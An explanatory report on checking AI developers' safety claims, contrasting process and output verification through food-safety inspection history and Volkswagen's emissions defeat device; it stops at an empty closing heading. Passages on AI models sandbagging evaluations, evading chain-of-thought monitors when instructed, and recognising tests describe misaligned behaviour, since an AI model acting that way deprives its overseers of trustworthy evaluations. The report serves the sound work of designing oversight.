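# Process-Based and Output-Based Verification of AI Developers' Safety Claims

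## What AI developers claim about safety, and two ways to check it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) regularly publish safety claims about their products. A company may report that a new system cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, that it refuses harmful requests, or that staff tested it before anyone used it. Customers, insurers, investors and governments rely on these claims but mostly cannot confirm them. There are two broad ways to check these claims. Output-based verification involves running the finished AI system and judging what it does. Process-based verification examines how the company made and managed the system, through records, site visits, interviews and observation.

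Both methods are far older than AI. Someone buying a used car can take it for a drive and test the brakes, which is output-based verification. They can also read the service book and call the garage that did the work, which is process-based verification. The drive may not reveal a belt that will snap next month, and the service book won't list a fault that no mechanic noticed.

For an AI system, the two kinds of verification differ in what the checker examines. An outsider who reruns a developer's hacking test on the system is doing output-based verification. Reading the developer's log of that test, or questioning the engineer who ran it, is process-based verification, even though the log records the system's outputs.

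### Models, checkpoints and safety frameworks

An AI system is built around a model, which is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer or a piece of code. Developers produce the weights by training, in which a computer runs the model on huge amounts of data and keeps adjusting the weights so that the outputs come closer to what the developer wants. Training starts with pre-training on general material, and later rounds teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A test result holds for the checkpoint that the tester ran, but the company may release a later one.

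Customers often use a model together with other software. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that two products Anthropic sells, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, use the same underlying model. Fable also has classifiers, which are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. A safety claim can therefore be true of one product and false of the other.

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, include Anthropic and its main rivals. They make most of their safety claims in two kinds of document. A system card describes one model's tests and known risks, often over hundreds of pages. A safety framework is a standing policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May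 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Most frameworks start from capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new protections. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Companies promise to guard a model's weights more closely and restrict what users can do as the model approaches a threshold. All twelve frameworks contained safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Only seven dealt with elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. All twelve also provided for revisions, so a checker has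 to know which version was in force when the company acted.

### Verification, evaluation and audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as the amount of computing power used in training. Evaluation is broader and covers any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation behind it. If a laboratory measures how well a model writes attack code but has no earlier claim to confirm, it is doing evaluation but not verification.

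In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. Audits can include both evaluation and verification. Brundage and colleagues use the term "frontier AI auditing" only for work by third parties with deep access to non-public information, and they grade it into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence it gives.

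The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, sorts outside checks by purpose. Assessors may confirm the developer's own tests, apply methods of their own choosing, or supply expertise the developer lacks. Confirmation can involve both methods of verification. Assessors check outputs when they rerun the developer's tests, and they check the process when they review a test's design or trace the argument from its results to a release decision.

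### Rules on technology, performance and management

Regulators in other industries have long had to choose between inspecting products and inspecting the firms that make them. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide a firm's work into planning, acting and output, and sort rules by the stage at which they apply. A technology-based rule applies to the acting stage and prescribes equipment or steps, such as a particular filter on a chimney. A performance-based rule applies to the output. It might cap workers' exposure to a chemical and let the firm decide how to stay under the cap. A management-based rule applies to planning. The firm must analyse its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them, and often keep records showing that it followed the plan. Some scholars call this last type "process-based" regulation.

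American rules on chemicals show how much management-based rules can vary. In 1984, an accident at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. In 1992, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted a rule that required firms to identify what could go wrong in each hazardous process, write operating procedures and arrange a compliance audit every three years. A Massachusetts law was less demanding. It required firms to plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals, but not to carry out the plans.

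In Coglianese and Lazer's analysis, the type of rule that suits an industry depends on how much it costs the government to measure output and how similar the firms are, both to each other and over time. Performance rules suit industries where output is cheap to measure. Technology rules suit industries where firms are similar and their methods are stable, since one prescription will fit them all. The case for management rules is strongest where output is hard to measure and firms differ or change quickly, because the firms then know much more about their own operations than the regulator does. That case depends on the regulator being able to make firms take the public goal seriously and act on their plans, since they will otherwise probably leave out whatever is expensive.

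A rule sets out what a company must do, and verification shows outsiders whether the company did it. Checking compliance with a performance rule requires output-based verification, while checking compliance with a technology rule or a management rule requires process-based verification. Frontier AI changes so quickly that a rule prescribing one technique would soon be out of date. It is much less clear whether anyone can reliably measure a model's dangerous abilities from its outputs, and much of the disagreement over how to verify AI companies' claims stems from that question.

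Some evidence falls between the two methods. A regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the inputs it uses, without a detector on the chimney, and Coglianese and Lazer count this as measuring output. Lawmakers treat the computing power used in training as a similar proxy for how dangerous a model may be. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and a California law sets one of 10<sup>26</sup>. This proxy is less reliable than the one for carbon dioxide because, as *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) points out, a developer could train a small but dangerously capable model below the threshold.

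### Five kinds of claim

Frontier developers make safety claims about five things: what a model can do, how it tends to behave, how well its safeguards work, what the company did, and what it is not doing.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) announced that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Capability claims can also set an upper limit on what a model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 stated that the model was no more capable overall than the company's existing Claude Fable 5. A series of successful attacks would confirm the claim about Astra, but the claim about Opus 5 holds only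 if the testers drew out the best that the model could do.

A model that can do harm may rarely do it, so developers also describe how their models tend to behave. OpenAI tested Astra in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks taken from its internal use. Astra drew about half as many flags as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol for serious misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that goes against what its developer or user intends. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found no long-horizon strategic deception and no sandbagging, which is performing below one's ability in a test. It also reported that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

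Claims about safeguards concern the measures meant to stop people from misusing a capable model. OpenAI wrote that Astra is significantly better than Sol at resisting jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get a model past its restrictions. The company cited offline tests and a programme in which people inside and outside the company tried to get past the safeguards. Safeguards may be part of the model's training or separate programs, like Fable's classifiers, and evidence about one kind does not apply to the other.

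Other claims are about the company's own conduct, including the tests it ran, the approvals it gave, the training methods it avoided, and its decisions about release. OpenAI said that it had introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation before any internal use of a model like Astra, and that it now encrypts checkpoints. In April 2026, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that it would not make the model generally available because of the large increase in its capabilities. It gave access to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Outsiders can see that a company has not put a model on sale, but they cannot see whether a particular internal check took place or whether a bad result would have stopped anything.

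The remaining kind of claim is about what a company is not doing, such as training a model it has not declared or moving faster than it promised. These claims became prominent in the autumn of 2026. In September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on making future models more capable. The waiting period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). If Anthropic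 keeps its word on pre-training, there will be no new model to test, and the claim covers every computer on which the company could have trained one.

Within each kind, some claims only describe and others also pass judgement. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in a standard test. The 94% figure is a measurement, but it becomes part of a judgement when someone uses it to argue that the model is safe enough to release. A checker then has to examine both the score and the threshold for calling the model safe enough.

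### How much an outsider can check

*From Claim to Check*, Archie Chaudhury's study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), collected 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators and asked whether a reader could validate each one using only the information released with it. Chaudhury used a six-field rubric to score how reproducible each claim was, meaning whether someone else could repeat the work behind it. Only 21% of the claims, about 13 of the 61, were directly verifiable. The rest failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the description of the test procedure was incomplete, or readers had no access to the setting in which the developer ran the evaluation.

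The sample is small, and Chaudhury presents the study as a proof of concept with a rubric made for it. A larger study at the same conference, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, had broadly similar results, though it used different documents and a different scale. It graded 412 claims from 68 model cards (short public descriptions of models) and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project. It found 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

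Vishwarupe and colleagues list the information that developers typically leave out. To check the 94% refusal rate, an outsider needs the prompts, the rules for judging answers, the scoring guide and the exact version of the model. Developers often withhold the prompts and the instructions they gave to raters. To check a claim that outside testers found no dangerous help with weapons, an outsider needs the testers' procedure and the reason for the chosen danger threshold, and developers almost never publish either. Even Claude Mythos Preview, which came with a public technical report, a risk assessment and independent evaluations, had redactions in key parts of its risk report.

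A low score in these studies does not mean that a claim is false or impossible to check. Developers have good reason to keep some material secret, since questions that test for weapons knowledge may help someone build a weapon. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore propose that authors show such material to reviewers in confidence. Where even that is too risky, they would let authors report the result but not use it to argue that a model is safe to release.

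### Error, deception and models that mislead

A false safety claim can begin as an honest mistake, which the developer has good reason to want to hear about. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outsiders who rerun a developer's tests often find errors in how the developer ran them, biases in the scoring, or results that shift with small changes in prompt wording. Reviewers also find reasoning errors, such as treating a failure to find a danger as proof that the danger is absent.

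A company may also deceive the public. Paris, Moon and Guo argue in *Don't Trust the Process* (2026) that when careful development takes time and money and rivals are racing ahead, developers may be tempted to misrepresent how well a system performs or overstate their commitment to responsible practice. Limits on outside access, which companies commonly justify by citing trade secrets, privacy and security, make this easier. A company can also deceive without inventing numbers, by softening or withholding negative findings, and Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows whether a company has done so.

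An AI model may mislead its own developer. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms in evaluations, can lead its developer to publish, in good faith, a capability claim that is too low. OpenAI found that when its researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could sandbag without being caught by monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI stressed that its evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. The finding shows that a model can sandbag undetected when instructed to evade monitoring, but not that any model has done so unprompted to distort a published result.

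A checker who is worried only about honest mistakes can start by looking for them in the company's own files. Catching a deceptive company requires evidence that the company could not have selected or altered. If the model is misleading people, the company's files may be wrong even if the staff kept complete and honest records of what they saw it do.

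## Food safety: why sampling the product gave way to controlling the process

According to Brundage and colleagues, food supply chains get more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI does. Until the 1960s, that scrutiny relied largely on testing finished food. Companies, and later governments, then moved much of the effort to the production steps where contamination can get in or staff can remove it, mainly because testing finished food is a poor way to find rare contamination.

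### How many samples it takes to find a rare defect

Suppose a fraction p of a factory's packets contain a dangerous bacterium. A packet picked at random is clean with probability 1 − p, and n packets picked at random are all clean with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Testing n packets therefore detects the contamination with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

Some of the strictest sampling plans for food require 60 samples. If 1% of the packets contain the bacterium, 60 samples will catch it only 45% of the time. A 95% chance of detecting it requires 299 samples, or about 3,000 if the contamination rate is 0.1%.

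| Share of packets with the bacterium | Chance that 60 samples catch it | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 29,956 |

When the fraction of contaminated packets, p, is small, an inspector needs about 3 divided by p samples for a 95% chance of finding at least one contaminated packet. This number hardly depends on batch size, as long as the batch is much larger than the sample. An inspector who finds nothing in 60 samples can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 5% of the packets contain the bacterium. Testing every packet isn't a solution, because the test destroys the food. Makers of sterile medicines have the same problem.

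The formula requires random samples, but contamination often clusters in packets that passed through the same dirty machine on the same morning. It also requires that the laboratory find the bacterium whenever a sample contains it. If the laboratory finds it only a fraction s of the time, s × p replaces p, and if s is zero, no number of samples will detect it. Finally, the formula requires that testing not change how the product behaves. This is true of milk powder, but a product controlled by software may behave differently during a test, and then even a very large number of tests may reveal nothing about ordinary use.

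### Food for astronauts

In 1959 the American food company Pillsbury became a contractor in a programme to develop food for space flight. Food poisoning in a space suit could be fatal, so NASA's Paul Lachance set strict limits on bacteria. Food Safety Magazine recounts that manufacturers had to test so much food to meet his requirements that little was left to use. NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone* likewise reports that in the early Gemini missions, Lachance's team tested finished food thoroughly and destroyed one batch after another.

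The team then turned to the production process. It looked for every point where a hazard could enter the food, set up a procedure to control each hazard, monitored those points regularly and documented the work. This method became Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP. A critical control point is a step where a producer can prevent or remove a hazard, or reduce it to an acceptable level. In *From Mercury to the ISS*, Dowdy traces the idea of critical control points to engineering and credits HACCP jointly to Lachance, Howard Bauman of Pillsbury and Mary Klicka of the US Army's laboratories.

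Unlike most regulators, NASA could refuse any food that was hard to make safe. According to *HACCP Is Dead*, published by the Institute of Food Technologists, the planners looked for a critical control point for each food, such as heating or irradiation, and left out foods that had no adequate one.

Pillsbury also adopted the method for its ordinary products, and the rest of the food industry first heard of it at a conference in 1971. Weinroth, Belk and Belk (2018), in *History, development, and current status of food safety systems worldwide*, describe how it then spread. In 1972 Pillsbury began teaching it to inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1985 the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed HACCP over random testing of food. The original plan had three principles. An advisory committee that resulted from the academy's report set out the present seven in 1992.

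### The seven principles applied to milk

Pasteurised milk is a good example because its safety depends mostly on one step. The plant heats raw milk to a set temperature, holds it there while it flows through a long tube, and then cools it.

| Principle | At a milk plant |
|---|---|
| 1. Analyse the hazards | Raw milk can carry Salmonella, Listeria and other bacteria that cause illness. |
| 2. Identify the critical control points | Heating is the step that kills these bacteria. |
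| 3. Set critical limits | The milk must stay at 72°C or above for at least 15 seconds. |
| 4. Monitor each control point | An instrument records the temperature at the end of the tube continuously, and a cap on the pump's speed guarantees the 15 seconds. |
| 5. Correct any failure | If the temperature drops, a valve sends the milk back for reheating, and staff look for the cause. |
| 6. Verify that the system works | Staff check the recording instrument against a second thermometer and test the milk for an enzyme that proper heating destroys. |
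| 7. Keep records | The plant keeps its temperature charts, instrument checks and notes of repairs for inspectors to read. |

"Verification" means something narrower in HACCP than it does for AI developers' safety claims. In HACCP, monitoring checks whether the milk is hot enough now, while verification checks whether the monitoring and the rest of the plan are reliable.

The enzyme test in the sixth row tests the product, but it doesn't depend on finding a rare defect. All raw milk contains the enzyme, phosphatase, which survives slightly more heat than the dangerous bacteria do. If a batch has had too little heat, nearly any sample from it will contain phosphatase, so p is close to 1 and one sample is enough. Finding Salmonella in the same batch might take thousands of samples. Neither the enzyme test nor the temperature chart will detect bacteria that get into the milk after heating, for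 example from a dirty filling machine, so a careful hazard analysis also has to cover those later steps.

### The 1996 meat and poultry rule

Raw meat has no equivalent of pasteurisation. A plant that grinds beef can keep the meat cold and the machines clean, but it cannot kill all the bacteria, so whoever cooks the meat has to do that. In 1993 more than 700 people fell ill and four children died in an outbreak of a dangerous strain of E. coli linked to undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box chain. As Weinroth and colleagues explain, the outbreak prompted the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) to issue a rule in 1996 making HACCP compulsory in meat and poultry plants.

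The rule paired inspection of the process with tests of the product. Each plant had to write and follow a HACCP plan. To check that the plans worked, USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) tested the plants' finished products for Salmonella. It set the pass mark for each product at its estimate of the national contamination rate, which was 7.5% for ground beef. A plant that failed three series of tests in a row would lose its government inspectors, and without them it could not legally sell meat.

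For ground beef, a series consisted of 53 samples, and a plant passed if no more than five were positive. A plant with a true contamination rate of 7.5% would pass a series about 80% of the time and fail three in a row less than 1% of the time. A plant with a true rate of 20% would pass a series only about 3% of the time. Fifty-three samples are enough to estimate how often something common occurs, but far too few to find a contaminant in one packet per thousand.

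### Supreme Beef v. USDA

Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company that ground beef, began using a HACCP plan in June 1998. That November, FSIS started testing its ground beef and found Salmonella in 47% of the samples. A second series of tests found it in 20.8%. The company objected that its own tests on parallel samples had found it in only 7.5%. In October 1999, when the company was heading for a third failure, FSIS moved to withdraw its inspectors, and the company sued.

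Supreme Beef argued that the bacteria came from the beef trimmings it bought, not from dirty conditions in its plant. USDA did not dispute the source, but replied that a plant must match its controls to the meat it buys, and that the Salmonella rate was a proxy for how good those controls were. Judge Patrick Higginbotham, writing for a federal appeals court, ruled for the company in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2001). The law let USDA act against meat that became dangerous because of insanitary conditions where a firm prepared, packed or held it. The Salmonella test measured only the finished meat, so without a measurement of the meat as it arrived, nobody could tell how much of the contamination came from the plant.

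The ruling rested on the wording of one American law and on the fact that ordinary cooking kills Salmonella, so its presence alone did not make raw beef illegal to sell. Higginbotham did not accept the company's broader argument that a test of the final product can never be a proxy for conditions in a plant. An earlier court had upheld a rule requiring producers of smoked fish to heat it in a set way, but Higginbotham distinguished that case because the rule governed what happened inside the plant.

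In any factory, the condition of the finished product depends on both the raw material and the processing, and a test of the finished product measures their combined effect. To judge the factory alone, an inspector has to test the material before and after processing or examine the process itself.

*Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (CIDRAP News, 2001) reported that the decision took away USDA's power to close a plant merely for exceeding the Salmonella limit. USDA kept testing, but now used failed product tests as a reason to inspect the process. Under the policy described in *USDA to continue testing for Salmonella* (Food Engineering), a plant that failed two series of tests would get an immediate, in-depth review of its food safety system.

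### Effects on contamination and illness

By 2003 USDA's economists estimated that HACCP had cut US foodborne illness by 20%, according to Weinroth and colleagues. It is hard to know how much of any improvement was due to the rule, because Salmonella infections had been falling in most of the country for a decade before it took effect.

Chui, Webb and colleagues (2009), in *Geographic variations and temporal trends of Salmonella-associated hospitalization in the U.S. elderly*, looked for a change in that trend. They found 27,790 hospital stays involving Salmonella between 1991 and 2004 in the records of Medicare, the public insurance scheme that covers about 95% of older Americans. Their statistical model accounted for the yearly summer peak and allowed the long-term trend to change at the start of 1997, when the first stage of the new testing began. Nationally, hospitalisations fell at the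 same rate before and after that date (p = 0.92 for the difference).

Hospitalisations began to fall on the Pacific coast, where they had been flat, but stopped falling in the states from Kentucky to Alabama. The study had no comparison group, so hospitalisations might have risen without the rule. The rule also reached plants in stages up to 2000, which would make a change in trend in 1997 harder to detect, and the records covered Salmonella from every source, including eggs and vegetables. The study is therefore weak evidence against HACCP, but it does not support the claim of a large national benefit for this age group.

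Contamination of the meat fell. Chui and colleagues cite a before-and-after study that found less Salmonella in broiler chickens, pigs and ground beef, and the number of chicken samples in which FSIS found Salmonella dropped by more than half between 2017 and 2021. Yet FSIS's *Proposed Regulatory Framework to Reduce Salmonella Illnesses Attributable to Poultry* (2022) acknowledged that the estimated rate of human infection had stayed about the same for two decades, at some 1.35 million cases a year.

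Part of the explanation may be that chicken accounts for almost 17% of foodborne Salmonella illness, so even if illness fell in proportion to contamination, halving the contamination would prevent only about 8% of those cases. The tests also recorded only whether Salmonella was present, not how much or which type. Heavily contaminated meat is more likely to make people ill, and of more than 2,500 types of Salmonella, FSIS associates fewer than 100 with human illness, while three types cause a third of all cases. A plant could therefore improve its score considerably by eliminating types that rarely make people ill.

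### Salmonella rules in 2026

In August 2024 FSIS proposed a rule that would have banned the sale of raw chicken and turkey products that reached a set level of Salmonella and contained a detectable amount of at least one of the most dangerous types. CIDRAP News' *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry* gives the level as 10 colony-forming units (roughly, living bacteria) per gram. Slaughter plants would also have had to sample birds near the start of processing and again after chilling, which would have provided the comparison missing from the test in the Supreme Beef case.

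FSIS withdrew the proposal in April 2025 after receiving 7,089 comments, many about its legal authority, the scientific basis for the limits and the burden on small producers. The agency wrote in *Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products* (2025) that it still supported the goal but needed to reconsider its approach.

A narrower limit formally remains in place. Since 2024 FSIS has treated raw breaded and stuffed chicken as illegal to sell if it contains one or more colony-forming units of Salmonella per gram. The agency planned to start testing in May 2025, moved the date to November, and then postponed it with no new date. According to FSIS's *Delayed Verification Sampling of Not Ready-to-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2025), the test gave too many false positives. A sample with a legal 0.9 units per gram had a 75% chance of reading as over the limit, and one with 0.5 units had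 a 40% chance. In June 2026 the advocacy group Consumer Reports asked USDA to release information about the testing methods, which the department had once considered adequate, according to The Daily Intake's *Consumer Reports Requests USDA to Release Information Regarding Salmonella Testing* (2026).

FSIS has meanwhile returned to focusing on the process, through a voluntary pilot announced in June 2026. Poultry plants can take part either by biomapping, which means sampling at many points along the line to see where Salmonella levels rise and fall (NCC Washington Report, *FSIS Launches Salmonella Biomapping Pilot for Poultry Processing Establishments*, 2026), or by adding a validated critical control point for Salmonella to their HACCP plan. To validate one, a plant needs scientific support that the step controls Salmonella under stated conditions, and then has to demonstrate that it can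 achieve those conditions on its own line (FSIS, *Constituent Update*, 2026).

FSIS will reward participating plants by judging them on as little as 13 weeks of its Salmonella results instead of the usual 52, so a plant that improves can clear a bad record sooner. Food Safety Magazine's *USDA-FSIS Announces Pilot Program to Evaluate Salmonella Control Strategies in Raw Poultry* (2026) notes that these plants may also ask to take fewer samples of their own. In *USDA/FSIS Would Rather Measure Salmonella Than Call It What It Is*, the food safety lawyer Bill Marler complains that the pilot "measures. It does not decide." His objection is fair as far as enforcement goes, because biomapping can show a plant where its process goes wrong but does not oblige anyone to keep the contaminated chicken off the market.

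### Where testing and auditing failed

The best-known case of cheating a product test is the Chinese milk scandal of 2008. Suppliers had watered down their milk to sell more of it, which lowered its protein content. Buyers estimated protein by measuring nitrogen and multiplying by about 6.4. The suppliers therefore added melamine, an industrial chemical that is two-thirds nitrogen by weight, so that each gram of melamine registered as more than four grams of protein. Melamine can cause kidney stones and kidney failure. By official count, about 300,000 infants fell ill and six died.

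Testing more samples would not have helped, because the protein test could not tell melamine from milk. In the sampling formula, s was zero, so a laboratory could have tested every carton without finding anything wrong. A specific test for melamine would have worked, but someone had to think of looking for it. A HACCP plan likewise controls only the hazards it lists. Melamine had already turned up in pet food ingredients from China the year before. Weinroth and colleagues describe how food safety systems in richer countries have since expanded to cover fraud and deliberate adulteration.

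In the United States, the case of Peanut Corporation of America showed that a plant can pass a process audit and still ship contaminated food. Salmonella in the company's peanut products made more than 700 people ill in 2008 and 2009, and nine died. A private auditor paid by the company had rated its Georgia plant "superior" in 2008. The company's own tests had found Salmonella several times, but it shipped the products anyway and sent some customers false certificates. State inspectors had not seen the positive results, and the FDA obtained them only after the outbreak had begun, using its powers under a bioterrorism law. A court later sentenced the company's head to 28 years in prison.

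Better inspections were possible. Nestlé, a potential customer, sent its own inspectors to the company's plants in 2002 and 2006 and decided both times not to buy. These inspectors were also checking the process, but Nestlé stood to lose if they missed something.

At Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, there was no comparable fraud. In July 2011 a private auditor gave its packing shed 96 points out of 100 and another "superior" rating. Within days people began falling ill from Listeria on its cantaloupes, and 33 of them died. The auditor had noted on the front page of the report that the farm washed its melons in water without disinfectant, but the rating did not reflect how serious this was. FDA investigators later found pools of water on the floor and second-hand equipment that was hard to clean.

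Government inspectors also saw much of what was wrong at the Boar's Head meat plant in Jarratt, Virginia. In the year before a 2024 Listeria outbreak, they wrote 69 reports of violations there, including mould, insects and meat residue on equipment. Ten people died after eating the plant's products, and production stopped only during the outbreak.

*USDA to expand testing at deli counters* (Beach, 2026) describes an expansion of sampling where shops slice and sell the meat, one of several changes to USDA's Listeria oversight since the outbreak. These tests may catch contamination that inspectors in a plant cannot see. At Jarratt, though, inspectors had already documented the warning signs, and the plant stayed open because nobody with the power to close it acted on them.

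## Vehicle emissions: when the product recognises the test

Unlike the salmonella on a chicken, a car's emissions can change during a test, because a computer controls the engine and the manufacturer programs the computer. In September 2015, in what became known as Dieselgate, the German carmaker Volkswagen admitted selling diesel cars with software that turned the pollution controls fully on only during official tests. According to the Congressional Research Service, 11 million vehicles worldwide reportedly had the software.

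### The laboratory test

Diesel engines produce a lot of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that aggravate asthma and help form ozone. Regulators limit how much NOx a new car may emit per kilometre, and they check compliance before the car goes on sale. In the European Union this check is called type approval. A laboratory tests a sample car that the manufacturer supplies, and a national authority then approves every car of that type. In the United States the manufacturer tests its own prototypes and certifies the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which repeats some of the tests.

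Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* why these tests are easy to cheat. The car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a speed prescribed for each second. The main American cycle, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 miles per hour. The rules also fix the laboratory's temperature and the car's condition. Regulators publish all of this so that any laboratory can repeat the test and every manufacturer faces the same one. Manufacturers therefore know in advance exactly what their cars will have to do.

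Diesel makers had a strong incentive to exploit that knowledge, because controlling NOx makes a diesel worse in other ways. Sending exhaust gas back into the engine cuts NOx but produces more soot. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, cited by Contag and colleagues, Volkswagen's soot filter could last only 50,000 miles at normal load but was required to last 120,000. Some cars store NOx in a trap, which fills up within 30 to 300 seconds, and the engine must then burn extra fuel for a few seconds to clean it. Others inject urea into the exhaust, and the owner has to keep refilling the urea tank.

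### How the software told the test from the road

Under American law, a defeat device is a feature that makes emission controls less effective in conditions that a driver can reasonably expect to meet, with exceptions for purposes such as starting the engine or protecting it from damage. General Motors used one before Volkswagen did. Between 1991 and 1995, it sold Cadillacs that switched to a dirtier fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, and official tests at the time took place with it off. The company paid an $11 million fine.

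Volkswagen's version was far more elaborate. When the engine started at ordinary temperature and air pressure, the software began in its test settings, which ran the emissions controls properly. It then compared the distance travelled over time with stored curves, which marked the range of distances a car would have covered at each moment of a known test cycle. Once the car's distance fell outside the range for every stored cycle, the software switched to its road settings.

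The software did not have to be very accurate, because the only mistake that mattered was classifying a test as an ordinary drive, which could have exposed the company. It therefore stayed in test mode until it detected signs that the car was not being tested. Misclassifying an ordinary drive as a test only kept the car's emissions low for longer than necessary. An AI model may also recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, even if nobody programmed it to do so.

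### The road study

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, hoped to show European regulators that diesels built to meet strict American emissions limits were clean in everyday use. It hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from some of these vehicles. The engineers had proposed a plan costing about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides on the study's origins by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

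*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports measurements from three cars, each fitted with a portable gas analyser and driven over five Californian routes, including a motorway, city streets and a mountain road. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air quality regulator, also ran two of the cars through the official cycle in its laboratory. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that the two cars with the highest emissions were Volkswagens; the third was a BMW.

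| Car | NOx control | On the road | In CARB's laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Trap | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Urea | 5 to 20 times the limit | Less than half the limit |
| BMW X5 | Urea | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road | Not tested |

Several innocent explanations did not fit the evidence. The engineers had checked all three cars for fault codes and found none. Engines emit more NOx when cold, but the road tests began with warm ones. The Passat averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, but it ran below the limit on flat stretches with the cruise control set to 120 km/h, so its emission controls evidently worked. Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against drawing conclusions about other vehicles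 from a sample of three.

### From a discrepancy to an admission

After the report came out in May 2014, CARB and EPA asked Volkswagen to explain the results. For more than a year the company blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled the cars for a software update, but CARB tested updated cars and found only a limited improvement. The company's engineers were apparently improving the defeat device while regulators were questioning the company. Contag and colleagues found that engine software for some Passats, also dated December 2014, contained a new check on the steering wheel. A car on a dynamometer doesn't need to be steered, so a turn of more than 20 degrees helped the software rule out a test.

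CARB widened its testing, and none of Volkswagen's explanations accounted for the results. The regulators then made clear that they would not certify the company's 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee, against his managers' instructions, told CARB that the cars treated their exhaust differently on the dynamometer than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted on September 3 that the cars had a defeat device.

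EPA issued a notice of violation on September 18 covering about 482,000 cars that emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The total rose to about 590,000 after the regulators found a device in larger engines too, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

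A product test exposed a fraud that other product tests had missed for about seven years. Repeating the official cycle would not have helped, because the software ran the emissions controls properly every time. The road drives worked because Volkswagen's engineers had not prepared the software for them, but the drives showed only that something was wrong. To find out what, the regulators needed further tests, an employee who talked, and the power to keep new models off the market. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the university engineers, credits the outcome to all three organisations: the ICCT initiated the study, his university investigated, and CARB "carried the torch".

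European officials already had similar evidence in 2011, when the European Commission's own research centre published road measurements of diesel cars that emitted several times the NOx limit. The Commission treated this mainly as a sign that the laboratory cycle was unrealistic and began work on a better test. The national authorities that had approved the cars did not press the manufacturers for an explanation the way CARB later did.

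### The duty to disclose

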